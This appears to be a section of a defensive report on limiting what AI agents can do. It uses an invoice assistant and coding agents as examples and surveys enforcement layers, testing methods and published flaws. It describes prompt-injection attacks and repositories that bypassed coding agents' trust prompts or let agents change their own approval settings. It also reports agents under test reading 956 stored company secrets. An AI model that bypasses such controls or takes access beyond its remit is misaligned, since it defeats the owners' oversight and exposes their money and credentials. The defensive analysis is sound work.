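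*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tests two defences, separately and together, on 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent. When agents exchanged structured fields but kept all their tools, 14.18% of the attacks still succeeded. When the tools were divided between the agents without structured fields, only two attacks (0.31%) did. With both defences, none succeeded. A designer with time for only one change should probably divide the tools. Some of the attacks might have failed on a second run even without a defence, because the same injection can work against a model on one run and fail on another.

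The parser also protects only against attacks that arrive as text. An attacker who runs code inside the coordinator, such as through a malicious plugin, can still change any supplier's account, because the coordinator has permission to do so. To limit this attacker to the same €150,000, the firm would have to remove that permission from the whole team and have a person add payees.

### Harm inside the bound

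The two controls limit how much an attacker can do with the permitted operations, but they don't show whether any of those operations is right. Muruaga explicitly leaves out the case in which a compromised agent makes a bad choice within its permissions, and Alhindi notes that the approval agent could approve a false invoice and still pass every capability check.

The company could therefore lose the full €150,000 to a dishonest approved supplier who sends forged invoices. Further rules can reduce this sum. If the checker also required an unpaid purchase order for every payment, the attacker could make the company pay only for things it had ordered, though perhaps before they arrived.

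An attacker can also do harm by preventing payments. Ten pointless payments of one euro would use up the day's allowance and leave genuine invoices unpaid. The bound covers only harm from the agent's actions, so it excludes late fees and damage to supplier relationships caused by missed payments.

Some harm comes only from combining operations, as with the lethal trifecta. If R contains both reading a confidential document and emailing a customer, a designer who assesses the two separately will underestimate the possible damage.

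Muruaga's system lets a company list combinations of operations that must not occur in one session. After an agent performs one operation in a combination, the system refuses the other. To test this without relying on a model to fall for an injection, Muruaga inserted the attack's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. The system stopped every attempt to steal data in AgentDojo's four simulated workplaces, where such attempts had succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without it.

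Attacks that damage data or manipulate the agent's actions were harder to stop. A separate rule, comparing each action with the task the user declared at the start, cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% and of manipulative ones from 90.5% to 12.1%. The protection also lowered the share of tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The guarantee against forbidden combinations holds only if someone has listed every dangerous combination beforehand.

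A bound in euros also leaves out private data. The invoice assistant has to read supplier records, and an attacker could have it copy some of them into the reference line of a payment to an approved payee. The company can calculate a second bound in the same way. If the lookup tool returns one supplier's record at a time and the checker allows 40 lookups a day, an attacker can obtain at most 120 records in three days. But three days is probably too optimistic here, because copying a record leaves the original in place. The company would see missing money on a bank statement, but it may not discover the copying for months.

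## Who enforces the limits and how to test them

The €150,000 bound for the invoice assistant holds only if an attacker can't change or bypass the program that refuses the eleventh payment of the day. The company therefore has to choose where that program runs, then test whether its limits hold.

### Five places to enforce a limit

Suppose the company wants to block any payment above €5,000. It could state the limit in the prompt, check it in the harness or a broker, rely on the kernel (the core of the operating system), or ask the bank to enforce it.

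An instruction in the prompt does not reliably stop a text attacker or a code attacker. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 models against eight attacks based on documented agent failures. The models that completed the evaluation refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. Eight attacks are too few to rank the models, but the spread shows how much the protection depends on the model.

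A check in the harness is ordinary code, so the text of an email can't change how it applies a rule. But *ActPlane* (2026) points out that such a check covers only the requests the harness handles. If the harness lets an agent run a script, the check doesn't cover what the script does next. Even a single command is hard to judge, because it can run more than it appears to. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes reading each command in two ways, strictly when deciding whether to approve it and broadly when deciding whether to refuse it. A code attacker can bypass all of these checks by altering or stopping the harness, which runs under the same user account.

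A broker can withstand both attackers if it runs where their code can't access it and the agent can't reach outside systems any other way. Kodathala connected two agent runtimes to an outside gateway but left their built-in command, file and web tools switched on. The model used these tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. Developers who add a broker therefore need to disable any tools that duplicate its functions and block direct network connections.

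The kernel can do that blocking. *Permission Denied* (2026) presents a framework for testing coding agents under such limits. The agent runs as an ordinary user who can't regain administrator rights, can write only to a small workspace, and reaches the network through a proxy it can't reconfigure. Every program the agent starts inherits these limits. Like the seL4 limits in Alhindi's experiment, they apply to both attackers, unless the kernel has a flaw the attacker can exploit.

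But the kernel can't enforce the €5,000 limit, because it controls files and connections and can't read the amount inside an encrypted payment order. File rules have gaps too, because they usually protect a path. *Anatomy* warns that a developer must also stop programs from renaming the file or its parent folder and then reading it under the new name.

If the bank enforces the limit, it applies to both attackers, and even to a thief who has copied the key. A service can also help detect copying. In Ganesan's proposed design, each login carries a counter that must increase, and the service revokes the credential if it doesn't, because that suggests someone has cloned the key. But the company can use only the limits a service offers. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that an agent that logs in to an MCP server can use every tool there, with no separate credential check for each one.

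| Where the limit runs | Holds against a text attacker | Holds against a code attacker | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | No | No | Depends on the model |
| Harness | For calls it sees | No | What a program does once it starts |
| Broker | If there is no other way out | If it runs behind a boundary and there is no other way out | Actions inside the sandbox |
| Kernel | Yes | Yes, barring a kernel flaw | The meaning of a request |
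| Service | Yes | Yes | Who caused the request |

For the invoice assistant, the broker is the best place to check the payee and the amount. The kernel can make the broker the only route to the bank, and the bank can apply whatever coarser limits it offers. The prompt should still mention the €5,000 limit, so that the model makes fewer calls that will be rejected.

### Repositories that switched off the checks

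Coding agents often read settings from the project folder, so whoever writes a repository also writes some of the agent's settings. The usual safeguard is a prompt when the user opens the folder, such as one asking whether they trust it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly found ways for a repository to bypass this prompt.

Anthropic received several reports about Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026, including three about code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. The program read the project's settings at startup, before asking for the user's agreement. Anthropic fixed this by making the program ignore those settings until the user accepts.

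*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) summarizes flaws in Claude Code that Check Point Research disclosed in February 2026. Some let a repository start programs before the user was asked for approval, and another let a repository redirect Claude Code's traffic, including its authentication tokens, to an attacker. One settings file could therefore defeat both controls by running forbidden commands and exposing a credential.

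NVD's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw that let a repository put Claude Code into a permissive mode and suppress the prompt asking whether the user trusts the folder. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.53. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 had a different flaw with a similar result. It let a repository pass for a folder the user already trusted, and Anthropic has since fixed it.

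Other companies' tools had related problems. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* reports a 2025 flaw that let the agent change its own approval settings, so an attacker only needed to plant text for the agent to read. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* covers research by the security company Adversa AI on tools from Anthropic, Google, Cursor and GitHub. All four ask the developer a single question, which in most cases defaults to "yes", and then start helper programs named in the project's files. The check works as designed, but a developer who presses Enter out of habit approves a stranger's program.

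Ganesan classes these flaws as failures of "in-agent controls", safeguards that run inside the process they are supposed to restrain. Each repair closes one path, and developers must also secure every later one. A limit outside the agent would have held whichever mode the repository selected, provided the agent's own program couldn't turn it off. *Anatomy* found that in the harnesses it tested, the most permissive mode also drops the operating-system sandbox. If the harness decides whether to apply a kernel limit, anyone who controls the harness can remove that limit, so it is safer for the program that launches the agent to set it beforehand.

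### People who approve 93% of requests

Many agents ask a person to approve risky actions, which makes the person part of the enforcement. Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of requests, from which Anthropic concluded that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is probably harmless and an attentive user would approve most requests too. How often users approve harmful requests would be a better measure, but Anthropic doesn't report it. Still, a user who approves almost every request has little reason to expect the next one to be dangerous.

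Anthropic responded by adding a sandbox that lets the agent work freely within set limits, and permission prompts fell by 84%. It also built an automatic mode in which a model approves or blocks commands in place of the user. This mode blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic describes it as an addition to a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

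The model usually writes the description in an approval request, so an attacker who controls the model can attach a calm explanation to a dangerous command. *Anatomy* requires the harness to show its own warning first, and suggests that notifications on a locked phone should let the user refuse a request but not approve it. When nobody is there to answer, as in a scheduled overnight run, the harness should refuse anything that needs approval.

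### One broker for both controls

A broker that checks payments and also holds the bank key is convenient because every request already passes through it. Kodathala's gateway works this way, with its rules and stored secrets on one machine that the agent has no credentials for. Kodathala acknowledges that an attacker who fully compromises that machine defeats the design. For the invoice assistant, this one compromise would let the attacker ignore the payment limits and copy the key, raising the possible loss from €150,000 to the full €400,000.

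A shared broker is also an attractive target because it may hold keys for many agents and services. *AI Identity* notes that anyone who compromises an MCP server similarly gains the permissions of every tool on it. On 1 June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected unauthorized access to a similar store, which held secrets for Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications. It advised affected users to replace their credentials. Kenney and colleagues caution that the disclosure doesn't show that the intruder took or used every secret. But users had to treat all their keys as exposed because they couldn't tell which ones were safe. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI read 956 stored secrets in the company's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

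Brokers are often new code, too. Anthropic found that the widely used isolation software in its products had held up, while a proxy it had written itself failed in the Cowork attack. A company that writes its own broker should expect it to be among the weaker parts of its system, so keeping every key there is risky.

The obvious remedy is to put the rules and the keys in separate components. This reduces what an attacker gains by breaking into the rule checker. They could approve any payment, but every payment would still have to go through the component that holds the key, and the company could end the attack by shutting that component down. If the checker also held the keys, the attacker could copy them and keep using them elsewhere until the company had replaced them all. Separation doesn't make the €150,000 bound more likely to hold, because the bound still depends on both controls.

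*SecureClaw* shows how separate components can work together. A gateway collects the details of each proposed action, including the recipient, the content and the person the agent is working for. It writes them in a fixed form and computes a code from them:

```
code = HMAC(secret key, complete request)
```

HMAC is a standard function that computes a code from a request, and nobody can forge the code without the secret key. A policy engine approves or refuses that code. The executor, the only component that can call outside services, recomputes the code from the request it is about to send. It refuses to act if the codes differ, or if the approval is old or already used. If a manipulated agent changes the recipient after approval, the code changes and the request fails. An attacker who takes over the gateway or the executor can still defeat the design.

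Separation adds little computing time. Kodathala's gateway needed at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. In the healthcare deployment that Maiti describes, an isolation layer called gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, compared with 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for a call to the model. Reading files in sequence took 20% to 40% longer, though this rarely delayed the agents.

The larger drawbacks are extra maintenance and lower reliability. Each component needs its own updates, and if one stops, payments stop. Anthropic at first ran all of Claude Cowork's agent inside a virtual machine, and any failure while that machine was starting made the product unusable. It later moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Customers also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Maiti observed that settings become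 inconsistent across a fleet of agents, so a protection on one machine is missing from another.

A small company may reasonably decide that it can't run three components well. It can still get some separation by using a different broker for each agent, as Maiti does, and giving each broker only the keys its agent needs. It could also keep only €50,000 in the account that the invoice assistant's key can reach. A thief who took over the broker could then steal that sum and whatever the company added before noticing, but not the full €400,000.

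### Testing what the agent can do

Having a rule doesn't guarantee that it works. *Anatomy* lists 30 requirements for a harness, and a developer checked their own harness against them. It met 11 and failed 14, and the other five went untested. The unmet requirements included deciding prohibitions first, approving only commands the harness reads exactly as the shell would, and hiding login keys from every tool. This is one developer's assessment of one product, but developers have little reason to exaggerate their own failures.

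A test of least privilege attempts every forbidden call, and every forbidden argument in calls that are otherwise permitted. A script should make the attempts, as in Alhindi's experiment, so that a model's reluctance can't hide a missing rule. For the invoice assistant, connected to a bank's test system, the list might begin like this:

| Must fail | Must succeed |
|---|---|
| Open a payroll record | Open a purchase order |
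| Pay €100 to an unlisted account | Pay €100 to a listed account |
| Pay €5,000.01 | Pay €5,000 |
| Make an eleventh payment within 24 hours, after midnight | Make the tenth |
| Make two payments at once when the limit allows one more | Make one of them |
| Add a payee with the assistant's credential | Add a payee with a manager's credential |

Testers should pair each forbidden attempt with a permitted one, because a refusal can have many causes. If a payment to an account that isn't on the approved list fails, the list may have blocked it, or the test system may be down. If a payment to a listed account succeeds a moment later, with nothing else changed, the list is the likely reason for the refusal. Testers should also check the bank's records, since a tool can return an error after the money has moved.

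The script should repeat each forbidden attempt through every route available to the agent, including its command line and any sub-agents. Kodathala's gateway could have passed every test sent through it while the agent's built-in tools remained unrestricted.

For coding agents, *Anatomy* adds tests of the harness itself. One tries the combinations of rule, mode and automatic approval and checks that the strictest refusal always takes precedence. Another puts a permissive setting in each file that a project can supply and checks that the setting has no effect until the user trusts the folder. A third saves an approval for a command that runs outside the sandbox, changes one character of the command, and checks that the harness asks for approval again.

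### Testing what the agent can see

To test credential isolation, a company can plant a fake key containing a string that appears nowhere else. The tester then knows exactly what to look for. The test could go as follows:

1. Store the fake key in the broker, where the bank key would normally be.
2. Have the agent complete some ordinary tasks and fail at others, so that it produces logs and error messages.
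3. Search everything the agent can read for the string and its common encodings. This includes environment variables, files, tool results, saved conversations and the text the harness sends to the model.
4. From inside the sandbox, send a request to a server that repeats the headers it receives and isn't approved for the key. The reply should contain only the placeholder.
5. Approve that server for the fake key and send the request again. The server's own log should show the key, but the reply that reaches the sandbox should not.

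The last step covers replies from an approved service, which the Corvic probes left out. The tester should repeat it with a compressed reply.

The search also needs a positive test. The tester can put a second marked string in a file the agent is allowed to read. If the search doesn't find that string, its failure to find the fake key proves nothing. Likewise, the test needs the server's log in step 5 to confirm that the broker adds the key, because a broker that never added keys would otherwise pass.

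*Anatomy* notes that a harness often runs its own file tools outside the sandbox that covers commands, so a file hidden from commands may still be readable through the file tools. Testing only from the command line would miss this. The paper recommends trying a hidden path, spelled three ways, in every tool that accepts a path. Inside the sandbox, the tester should also try to rename the file, rename its folder and reach it through a link.

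It is best to run the isolation tests with the payment rules set to allow everything, because otherwise the checker might refuse the request that would have exposed the key, and the leak would go unnoticed. One system can score very differently on the two kinds of test. *SecureClaw* reports that Faramesh, a rival defence, stopped every attack on a benchmark of harmful actions, but on a benchmark of leaks, private data escaped in 93.95% of cases, the same rate as with no defence.

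The same evaluation shows why tests should measure useful work as well as attack success. Faramesh and SecureClaw both stopped every attack in the benchmark of harmful actions, so they would look equally good on that measure alone. But agents completed 3.7% of their tasks with Faramesh and 88.9% with SecureClaw. Faramesh didn't cause the low figure, since undefended agents completed only 0.85%. SecureClaw's developers ran this comparison, so the size of the gap deserves some caution.

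Individual rules can also block legitimate work. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kodathala's gateway stopped all seven calls that served an attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. *Anatomy* therefore pairs its prohibitions with ordinary jobs, such as running a project's tests or working in a subfolder. If a new rule breaks one of these jobs, the developer can fix the rule before users switch to a more permissive mode to get their work done.

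A company should repeat both sets of tests whenever it updates the agent, the broker or a tool. The Claude Code flaw that began in version 2.1.63 came after the fix in version 2.1.53, so a company that last tested the fixed version would have missed it.
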